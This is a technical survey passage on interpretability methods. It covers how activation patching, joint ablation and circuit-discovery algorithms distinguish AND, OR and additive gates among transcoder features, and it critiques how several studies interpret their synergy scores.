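Transcoders can complicate this comparison by splitting one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. If a "say Austin" feature is inactive on a prompt with only one of its inputs, a similar feature may have been active instead. The researcher should check related features before concluding that the missing input was necessary.

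Birardi and Paulo varied their prompts but didn't design them as close contrasts. They suggest that prompts differing minimally in one concept would be considerably more informative. Such prompts can show that a target follows an AND rule across several inputs, but they don't isolate the effect of one parent, because even a minimal change can alter attention patterns, normalization and other active features. Isolating that effect requires holding the prompt fixed and changing the parent's activation directly.

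## Telling AND from OR by removing and restoring inputs

To change a parent's activation while keeping the prompt fixed, researchers often copy in the activation that the same component had on a different prompt. This is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two versions, both of which need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior of interest, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some relevant way. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the behavior stops, that component was necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives one component its activation from the clean prompt. If the behavior returns, that component was sufficient.

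AND and OR gates respond to these interventions in opposite ways. The table uses the toy transformer from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, in which heads A and B each output 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, except that B outputs 1.5 in the additive case.

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, A removed | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
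| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

When both inputs are active, removing A turns off an AND gate but leaves an OR gate unchanged. When both have been removed, restoring only A turns the OR gate back on but not the AND gate. An additive gate responds in both tests, so a researcher who only removes inputs could mistake it for an AND gate.

When a target has many parents, noising tests each parent with all the others present, and denoising tests each parent alone. If the corrupted run sets every parent to zero, noising in effect compares a parent's edge with the margin m, and denoising compares it with the effective threshold τ. Neither result implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a set of components "the mechanism" when they have shown only that it is sufficient,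 and recommends testing in both directions.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. Denoising the head or the word "Peace" alone doesn't restore the answer, but denoising the neuron does, because its clean value reflects both words. Denoising can therefore find the output of an AND gate but miss its inputs.

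### AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* applies these ideas to circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a model that carries out a task. Each edge in a circuit runs from a sender to a receiver, and the paper classifies each receiver as an AND, OR or ADDER (additive) gate by how its senders combine.

The study derives two corollaries:

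- Noising finds all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not all the edges of OR gates. Denoising finds all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not all the edges of AND gates.
- The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behavior contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, since losing one input is enough to turn an AND off.

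The first corollary leads to a rule for classifying edges. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

### Greedy search, learned masks and gradients

The study tested three ways of searching for edges. ACDC, the greedy method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backward from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently dropping those that have little effect. EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates every edge's effect from gradients.

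On the toy transformer, all three methods found both inputs of the ADDER gate in both directions. They differed on the other gates:

| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (greedy) | Both inputs | One | One | Both |
| EdgePruning (mask) | Both inputs | One | One | Both |
| EAP (gradient) | Both inputs | None | None | Both |

ACDC finds only one input of the OR gate because it removes inputs in sequence. Removing A has no effect while B is present, so ACDC drops A. Removing B then turns the gate off, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. EdgePruning also keeps one input, because the gate needs at least one to turn on and the optimization removes the other to make the circuit smaller. Which input it keeps depends on the mask's initial values.

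EAP finds neither input because the OR function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is flat when both heads are on and x = 2. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the same function to show how gradients fail. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the slope at x = 2 is zero. The AND gate, ReLU(x − 1), is flat at x = 0, where denoising starts.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* attributes this failure to leaving all the other edges in place while scoring each one. Exact patching of one edge at a time measures each edge's effect more accurately but also leaves the others in place, so it would still miss both inputs of the OR gate. Finding them requires removing inputs in combination or starting from the corrupted run.

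Gradients are even less suitable for transcoder features. The toy OR gate responds as soon as its input rises above zero, but a feature with a positive effective threshold does not. In the two-parent example, restoring A raises the θ = 2 feature's activation from 0 to 3, but the slope at the corrupted run is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. For both the θ = 2 and θ = 5 features, gradients estimate a loss of 3 from removing A and no gain from restoring it, so the classification rule would label both AND gates, although only the θ = 5 feature is one.

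In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) improve gradient estimates by adding a second-derivative term. A version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. But their analysis assumes smooth functions, and they leave the extra nonlinearity of sparse autoencoder encoders to future work. For the θ = 2 feature, the second derivative at the corrupted run is zero, so the single-step correction changes nothing. The five-step version would estimate a gain of 0.6 instead of the true 3, because only its last step starts above the threshold, so telling AND from OR at a transcoder feature requires real interventions.

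### Results on GPT-2 Small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tested the framework on GPT-2 Small with three tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | A number from 18 to 99 |
| Agreement | "Many girls insulted" | "themselves" |

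To check the classification, the researchers removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change in the model's output on the indirect object task. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The classification did not use paired removals, so these results give it some independent support.

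The researchers then compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At the same number of edges, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged performance more than removing one found with noising alone. When run in isolation, these two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well, and circuits found with denoising alone did worse. These results agree with the second corollary, but the researchers acknowledge that the similar performance in isolation makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage for the combined method.

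Circuits found with both interventions also varied less between random seeds than those found with noising alone. For 5,000-edge circuits on the indirect object task, they differed from one another by about 510 fewer edges with EdgePruning, 127 fewer with ACDC and 15 fewer with EAP. The small reduction for EAP makes sense because it finds no OR edges under noising, so its noising-only circuits can't vary in which OR edges they include.

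The AND gates that ACDC found on this task usually combined components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, needed input from both a head that detects duplicate tokens and a head that tracks the previous token. OR gates mostly combined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. If transcoder features follow this pattern, two parent features with unrelated meanings are better candidates for an AND than two with nearly the same meaning.

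OR gates in real models can be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "backup heads", which take over when another head is disrupted, to OR gates. They cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing the original head still had a visible effect. A researcher who expected removing one input to have no effect might mistake such a gate for an ADDER.

Later work uses the same three gates. *CLUE* (2025) applies them to unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns circuits from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B into logical clauses and uses a solver to find conflicts between tasks. The nodes in these circuits are weight matrices, while those in the GPT-2 study are attention heads and MLPs. None of this work classifies the inputs of a transcoder feature, and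 a whole MLP can contain thousands of different gates.

### Matching the noising and denoising cutoffs

Noising and denoising each count an edge as found if its effect exceeds a cutoff. If the denoising cutoff is too strict, an ADDER edge can pass under noising but fail under denoising, and the rule will wrongly assign it to an AND gate.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* measures this problem with a misalignment score. After one edge in a true AND gate is removed, removing a second changes little, whereas in an ADDER the second removal has a further effect. The score for the AND edges compares the effect of that second removal in the full set with its effect in subsets. A similar score for the OR edges assumes that removing only one of them changes little.

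The researchers fixed the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges. Many ADDER edges ended up in the AND set when the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising circuit, and in the OR set when it was much larger. Both scores were acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so the researchers used the same number of edges for each.

Comparing two circuits with the same number of edges makes it impossible to learn how common each gate is. Removing the edges they share leaves equal numbers in each, so the AND and OR sets must be the same size. A network with 80 AND edges and 20 OR edges could not be classified correctly. The proportions also depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges.

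### Corrupted prompts and later gates

The result also depends on which inputs the corrupted prompt changes. Suppose the clean prompt is 36+59 and the target is the "_6 + _9" feature. If the corrupted prompt is 36+58, the "_6" input is present in both runs, so restoring "_9" alone activates the target, and removing "_9" silences it. The rule would then classify "_9" as an ADDER edge and miss "_6" altogether. If the corrupted prompt is 37+58, both inputs change, and the rule can identify the AND.

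Later gates can hide an AND gate when researchers measure only the model's output. Suppose a target needs both A and B, but either the target or another feature, D, is enough to produce the output. Removing A turns off the target, but D still produces the output. Restoring A alone doesn't activate the target. Neither intervention changes the output, so both methods miss A. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* avoids this problem in its theoretical analysis by assuming that every receiver connects directly to the output, but most features in an attribution graph don't.

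Measuring the target itself solves this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda mention the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature as a possible measure. For a thresholded feature, though, the verdict can depend on whether one measures how strongly it is active or only whether it fires. In these examples, every parent has an edge of 3 and b = 0:

| Target | Activation when one parent is removed | Activation when one parent is restored | Verdict from strength | Verdict from firing |
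|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 5, two parents | 6 → 0 | 0 → 0 | AND | AND |
| θ = 2, two parents | 6 → 3 | 0 → 3 | ADDER | OR |
| θ = 5, three parents | 9 → 6 | 0 → 0 | AND | No edges found |

The target in the last row fires when at least two of its three parents are active. Removing one parent lowers its activation, so the rule classifies it as an AND, even though no single parent is necessary. Removing or restoring one parent doesn't change whether the target fires, so that measure misses all three parents. Identifying the two-of-three condition requires changing parents in pairs.

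### A 2 × 2 experiment on one transcoder feature

A more direct test would choose one target and two parents, A and B, and measure the target with each parent present or absent. This is a proposal: no published study appears to have done it for a transcoder feature. It would work as follows:

1. Choose a clean prompt on which A, B and the target are active, and a similar corrupted prompt on which A and B are both silent.
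2. Run the clean prompt with both parents unchanged, with A set to its corrupted value, with B set to its corrupted value, and with both.
3. Run the corrupted prompt with both parents unchanged, with A restored, with B restored, and with both.
4. Record the target's pre-activation h and its activation in all eight runs, letting attention, normalization and other features respond.

The activation shows whether the target behaves like an AND, while h helps to show where the inputs combine. Suppose θ = 5, and compare a target that combines A and B itself with one that receives them only through an earlier feature that needs both:

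| Parents present | h if the target combines them | h if an earlier feature combines them | Activation in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations are identical in both cases, but the pair interaction in h is 0 when the target combines the inputs and 6 when an earlier feature does. If h is additive and the activation is not, the AND comes from the target's own threshold. If h contains an interaction, some earlier step combines the inputs, perhaps another feature, attention or normalization. The values of h also show how close each parent alone comes to activating the target.

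Both prompts are useful because the interaction between two parents can depend on which other parents are active. In the four-parent example, p1 and p2 do not interact in determining whether the target fires on the clean prompt, where p3 and p4 can together replace p2. If all four parents are inactive on the corrupted prompt, restoring p1 and p2 makes the target fire but restoring only one of them does not, so the pair looks like an AND.

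Existing software can do most of this. In *circuit-tracer*, a user specifies a feature's layer, position and number and a new value for it, and the library returns the new output scores and feature activations. Hanna and colleagues also include a mode that patches only direct effects, but it would mainly confirm the edge arithmetic. For an inactive target feature, the researcher would still have to compute h from the transcoder's encoder.

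Some published experiments use parts of this design. Birardi and Paulo changed city, state and capital features in every combination and let attention change in response. But they measured the model's answer, not the response of a particular feature. Each change also amplified some features while suppressing others, so the results don't show what happens when one parent is absent. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) measures later features after removing triplets in every combination, but it uses sparse autoencoder features in a model of biological cells.

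*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ablates and patches transcoder features that help a language model detect when researchers have steered its internal state. No small subset of the features that carry evidence of the steering was necessary or sufficient for detection. A 2 × 2 test on two of these features would probably show almost nothing, so a researcher would need to treat each large group of them as a single parent.

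### The integration-feature experiment

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) used a 2 × 2 design to study how features combine, but varied the text instead of parent features. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model then predicted the autoencoder's reconstruction errors from its features, using both separate contributions and products of pairs. Another autoencoder split part of that model's internal representation into 7,500 "integration features".

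The test texts were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Integration feature 4022 responded most strongly to the differences between these four conditions (F = 26.72, p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹). Claflin then set this feature to several multiples of its value, from −4 to 4, and measured the effect on the scores of four groups of words:

| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "therefore" | "devastated" |
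| Casual | "yeah" | "totally" |

The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (interaction F = 5.06, p = 0.027). The interaction came from casual, emotional words, which moved in the opposite direction from the others. A comparison feature that did not respond to the text conditions showed no systematic pattern, and changing the second model's linear weights produced no interaction.

This is weak evidence of a conjunction. Claflin chose feature 4022 for its sensitivity from among 7,500 features, so a p-value of 0.027 is modest support. The interaction is also in the feature's effect on output words, and that effect could differ between the four groups even if a single input were enough to activate the feature. The result for the text conditions is much stronger, but separate responses to formality and emotion could produce it. Products of pairs also contributed little to the second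 model, whose linear terms accounted for 95.5% of its correction to the autoencoder's errors.

A direct test would suppress feature 4022's inputs separately and together. Claflin had already identified one ordinary feature for formality and one for emotion, so the same four-run comparison could show whether feature 4022 needs both.

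## Joint ablation of features and how to read its sign

When a researcher suppresses two features separately and then together, the joint effect may be smaller or larger than the sum of the separate effects. An AND gate makes the joint effect smaller than the sum when the experiment removes inputs, and larger only when the experiment adds them. A larger joint effect is often called synergy and seems to show that the features work together, but in a suppression experiment an AND gate would not produce it.

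### Why the sign depends on the experiment

In the two-parent example, removing either parent of the θ = 5 feature lowers its activation from 6 to 0, so the two single effects sum to 12. Removing both parents together also lowers the activation by only 6. If the experiment instead starts with both parents inactive, adding either one alone has no effect, while adding both raises the activation by 6.

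The θ = 2 feature gives the opposite result for firing, because only removing both parents silences it. Its activation is simply additive.

| Target and measure | Removing: sum of single effects | Removing: joint effect | Adding: sum of single effects | Adding: joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 5 (AND), activation | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| θ = 2 (OR), firing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 2, activation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

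The sign also depends on how losses are recorded. If a loss of 6 is recorded as +6, the joint effect minus the single effects is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 for the AND. If it is recorded as −6, the same runs give −6 − (−6) − (−6) = +6, which is the pair interaction. An interaction score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers removed or added inputs and how they recorded losses.

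### Zero synergy in a single-cell model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (March 2026) looked for synergy among groups of three features in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. The study used eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven of the triplets, all three features related to the same biological pathway, such as cell division. For each triplet, the study set every combination of one, two or three features to zero and measured the effects on layer 17 features in 200 cells.

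It then compared the joint effect with the sum of the single effects:

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

Each d is the standardized effect of an ablation on one layer 17 feature. An R above 1 counts as superadditive (synergistic). Of 5,000 cases with at least one significant effect, 4,703 (94.1%) were subadditive, 290 (5.8%) were additive and 7 (0.14%) were superadditive. The study concluded that the model has "no higher-order logical gates" that need several of these features at once.

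That conclusion doesn't follow, because the effects come from ablation. The table shows what R would be for several kinds of target, where 1 means the removal silences the target and 0 means the target keeps firing.

| What the target needs | One removed | Two removed | All three removed | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The last feature in a chain, A → B → C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
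| Any two of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 | Superadditive |
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 1 | Superadditive |

A three-way AND is strongly subadditive, so the study would have counted it as evidence against gates. The rarity of superadditive cases suggests instead that few targets needed only one or two of the tested features, regardless of which ones.

The study attributes its results to redundancy, with each feature separately capturing a sufficient representation of its pathway. But if any one feature were enough to keep a target active, removing one would have little effect and removing all three would have a large, superadditive effect. The last feature removed would also matter most, yet the study found that once two features were gone, removing the third usually added almost nothing. This finding fits an AND gate, which turns off when any one input is removed.

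A chain of features would give the same sign as an AND gate, and a chain is quite likely here. The residual stream carries information forward, so features for one pathway at layers 0, 5 and 11 may represent the same signal at three depths. Ablating the layer 0 feature could then silence the other two, which one could check by recording them after the ablation. One could also ablate all three and restore only the layer 11 feature, which should reactivate the target in a chain but not in an AND gate.

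The ratio R also ignores signs. If three ablations change a target by +1, +1 and −1 and their effects add, the joint effect is 1 and R is 1/3.

Second, d is Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, so the d values of additive effects need not add. Suppose three ablations have equal and independent effects, and d uses the standard deviation of the change across cells. The joint ablation triples the mean change but multiplies the standard deviation by only √3, so R is √3/3, or about 0.58. For pairs, R is about 0.71. The study's averages were 0.59 for triplets from one pathway and 0.74 for pairs. The paper does not specify which standard deviation it used, so the match may be a coincidence, but purely additive effects could have produced these numbers.

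The study therefore provides almost no evidence for or against AND gates. In GPT-2 Small, AND gates usually combined components with different functions. If the same is true in Geneformer, the study's choice of triplets also made AND gates harder to find, because only one triplet mixed pathways (DNA damage response and cell division). That triplet accounted for four of the seven superadditive cases.

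### Synergy as a guide to pruning

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses interactions to decide which features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are worth interpreting. Its basic method, feature attribution patching (FAP), uses gradients to estimate how the difference in a feature's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt affects the output. It keeps the K features with the largest scores on each prompt, counting a feature separately at each token position. Features just below the cutoff may have little effect individually but matter in combination with features above it, so a second method, FAP-Synergy, tries to recover them.

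For a borderline feature b and a retained feature c, synergy is

Syn(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the task metric the features recover relative to a baseline. Since M measures recovery, an AND gives a positive value and redundancy a negative one. FAP-Synergy calculates the score with eight retained partners, takes the median and divides it by the partners' typical individual effect. It then adds three times the result to the feature's standardized base score if the result is positive, and ignores it otherwise.

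In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, a layer 0 feature for tokens that start with J was just below the cutoff. Its synergy with a layer 5 feature for given names was +0.156, and its synergy with a layer 0 feature for "Jacob" was −0.375. The negative value makes sense because the J and "Jacob" features provide evidence of the same name.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the synergy is positive because the J feature strengthens the given-name feature. But if restoring the given-name feature means setting it to its clean activation, that activation already includes any help from the J feature. The two effects would then overlap, and the synergy would be negative. A positive value points to some later component that combines the two features. The score doesn't identify that component, because M measures only the model's output.

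FAP-Synergy improved pruning when the budget was small. The table gives the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the pruned and original models, where lower is better. The two tasks are the indirect object task and completing the documentation of a Python function.

| Task and model | FAP, K = 50 | FAP-Synergy, K = 50 | FAP, K = 100 | FAP-Synergy, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
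| Indirect object, Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Documentation, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Documentation, Gemma 2 2B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On the indirect object task, FAP needed about 75 features to match FAP-Synergy's result with 50. At K = 200, the two were practically equal. This comparison suggests that interactions contain useful information, but other methods can do as well without it. On Gemma at K = 50, a method that patches one feature at a time scored 0.81 on the same task.

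These gains also don't measure how common AND gates are. If a borderline feature forms an AND with only one of its eight partners and acts independently of the rest, its median synergy is zero, so FAP-Synergy doesn't help it. One would have to look at the separate pair scores to find individual gates.

### Edges that share a target

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, analyze interactions between edges in a graph of attention heads and MLPs. They replace what an edge transmits on a clean prompt with what it transmits on a corrupted one, and let δ be the resulting change in a task metric. The interaction between two edges is

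I = δ_12 − δ_1 − δ_2

These are signed changes, so I is positive for an AND even though the experiment removes inputs.

If both edges enter the same component, their messages add before the component processes them. Let u be the component's clean input, d₁ and d₂ the changes in the two messages, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the input. For a smooth metric, Tan and colleagues prove that

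I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ d₁ᵀ H(u + s d₁ + r d₂) d₂ ds dr

Here s and r are the strengths of the two changes, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full replacement). For small changes, I is approximately d₁ᵀ H(u) d₂, so an edge can interact with one neighbor and not with another, which a single score per edge cannot represent.

The approximation fails for a thresholded feature because second derivatives do not capture the threshold. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation does not apply directly at a ReLU's kink, the point where the unit starts to fire, while the definition of I with three δ terms remains valid there.

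They also distinguish edges that enter the same component from edges that follow one another along a path. On a path, patching the later edge can overwrite the effect of patching the earlier one. Patching both then has about the same effect as patching either alone, so I has the same sign as for an AND. We therefore need to know how two edges connect before calling their interaction a gate.

Tan and colleagues use this analysis to motivate a graph neural network that predicts which edges belong to a circuit. On 16 test cases with known circuits, its median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 when edges could not exchange information. They caution that interactions may not explain the difference. The network scores individual edges, so it doesn't identify which pairs form a gate.

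The three studies' scores have different signs for the same gate:

| Study | Score | AND | OR (firing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* | Joint loss divided by the sum of single losses | Below 1 | Above 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Joint recovery minus single recoveries | Positive | Negative |
| Tan and colleagues | Joint signed change minus single signed changes | Positive | Negative |

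### What a rank correlation can miss

Standard tests of attribution graphs remove one feature at a time and check whether the graph predicted which effects would be large. A graph can pass this test perfectly without revealing a conjunction. Suppose the four-parent target is a JumpReLU feature with edges of 4, 3, 2 and 1, b = 0 and an activation of 10. The table shows how much activation it loses at two thresholds.

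| Removed parent | Share of the edges | Loss at θ = 6.5 | Loss at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| p2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| p3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| p4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The target is a conjunction at θ = 6.5, but any one parent is enough to activate it at θ = 0. The rank correlation between edge shares and losses is 1 in both cases, because it depends only on the order of the losses. Single ablations show that p1 is necessary at θ = 6.5, but not that p3 and p4 can together replace p2.

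Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 with this kind of test. Their test has no joint ablations, so it can't detect an OR gate whose inputs can substitute for each other. It also records a silenced target only as a large effect.

Their data could still help find conjunctions. If two different ablations each silence a target, that target is a good candidate, and one could count such targets without new experiments. In three example graphs, Ameisen and colleagues saw relatively few cases in which a feature with low influence had a large effect. Small but necessary edges, like an edge of 5 in an AND with an edge of 47, may therefore be uncommon in those graphs.

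Testing pairs would also be feasible for a pruned graph. One of their acronym graphs has 55 nodes at the default pruning setting, so there are at most 1,485 pairs, and only those that share a target need a joint ablation.

### Measuring the pre-activation

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model, and validated them with a related test. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each one in the original model, and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29. The average rank correlation between these changes and the graph's predictions was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.55 for those that explain a text feature. They call the 0.68 comparable to the 0.72 for language models, but note that the tests are not identical.

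The difference matters for conjunctions because the parents' contributions to the pre-activation h add. Even ablating both parents together in the two-parent example would show no interaction in h. Mazur and colleagues have good reasons to use h when building the graph, because the edges decompose it exactly and it remains informative when a feature is inactive. But a validation that measures only changes in h cannot detect a conjunction created by the target's threshold.

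The missing information would be easy to recover. The transcoders use ReLU, so a target becomes inactive when h drops to zero or below. The experiment recorded h before and after each removal for 870 ordered pairs of features per graph, so one could count how often a single removal deactivated a target.

One of their other experiments shows how much single interventions can miss. They found a feature that is active when the prompt mentions a dog and has negative edges to cat features. Annotators judged 36 images for each intervention without knowing which one had produced them:

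| Intervention on dog prompts | Images with a cat |
|---|---|
| Suppress the dog features | 2.8% |
| Reverse the feature that inhibits cats | 0% |
| Both | 36.1% |

The joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects, which for suppression suggests an OR. Either the dog features or the inhibiting feature may be enough to keep a cat out of the image, so a cat appears only when both are suppressed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the interventions had different strengths, but the joint intervention used the weaker strengths, so extra strength can't explain its larger effect. The experiment doesn't locate the OR at a particular feature, because all the interventions reversed features instead of setting them to zero, and the outcome was an image.

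### Null results from single ablations

An input to an OR gate can look irrelevant if the researcher suppresses it alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features related to green that are active when a model answers a question about the color of grass. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second changed nothing, which the researchers took to suggest that the second feature doesn't cause the answer on this prompt. Its connections to later features supported their view that it concerns numerical color codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

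That evidence makes their interpretation plausible, but the null result alone shows only that the feature was not necessary. It might still contribute when the other green feature is absent. Comparing the effect of suppressing both features with the effect of suppressing only the other one would test this.

Null results of this kind are common in CLTs. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a single feature often had no effect on the output, which they attributed to redundancy and compensation by other features. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect.

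### Constrained and iterative patching

A joint ablation also has to let a silenced target affect what comes after it. This is complicated in a CLT because one feature writes to many layers. Subtracting the feature's output at each layer can count its effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this.

In constrained patching, the researcher calculates the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers once, from the original run, and holds them fixed, so features inside the range can't pass on any response to the intervention. The original model then computes all later layers normally.

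In iterative patching, the researcher recalculates the CLT's features layer by layer within the range, so each feature responds to earlier changes. A target feature that falls below its threshold therefore stops writing to later layers.

Suppose A is in layer 1 and the θ = 5 target is in layer 7. A's edge of 3 consists of six contributions of 0.5, one written at each of layers 1 to 6. The target feeds a later feature in layer 9. The result of ablating A depends on the method and the range:

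| Method and range | Target's pre-activation | What the later feature receives from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, layers 1–8 | 3 (silent) | Its original input |
| Constrained, layers 1–6 | 3 (silent) | Whatever the original model now produces |
| Iterative, layers 1–8 | 3 (silent) | Nothing |

In the first row, the target is silent but its old output remains in the fixed MLP outputs, so a researcher who looked only at the later feature could wrongly conclude that A was unnecessary. Ending the range just before the target avoids this mistake because it removes A's whole edge and still lets the original model respond from layer 7 onward. A range covering only layer 1 would be too short. It would directly remove just 0.5 of A's edge, and the target would keep firing unless the layers in between changed its input further.

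Ameisen and colleagues expected the same pattern in their acronym example. The "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Extending the range into those layers should weaken the effect, because the later features can no longer pass on their response. In most of their case studies, they tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it hard to compare effect sizes between features.

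Their correlation of 0.72 comes from constrained patching over the source feature's layer and the next two. Direct effects on targets within that range were nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so targets beyond it are more informative, because they respond through layers that the original model recalculates. In the layer 7 example, though, patching over this range would directly remove only half of A's edge.

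Iterative patching captures more of the indirect effects, but repeatedly encoding and decoding the internal vector accumulates errors. Within the patching range, it also follows the CLT's logic instead of the original model's. If the CLT has an AND gate that the model lacks, iterative patching still shows the target turning off and affecting later features. Constrained patching that ends before the target is a better test of the model, because the original MLP determines what happens next.

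Comparing constrained and iterative patching can also distinguish an AND from a chain, which joint ablation alone could not do in the single-cell study. Suppose A affects the target only by activating B, and the patching range includes B but not the target. Under constrained patching, removing A leaves B's output unchanged, so the target stays active. Under iterative patching, removing A turns off B, which turns off the target. If the target instead needs separate inputs from A and B, removing A turns it off under both methods.
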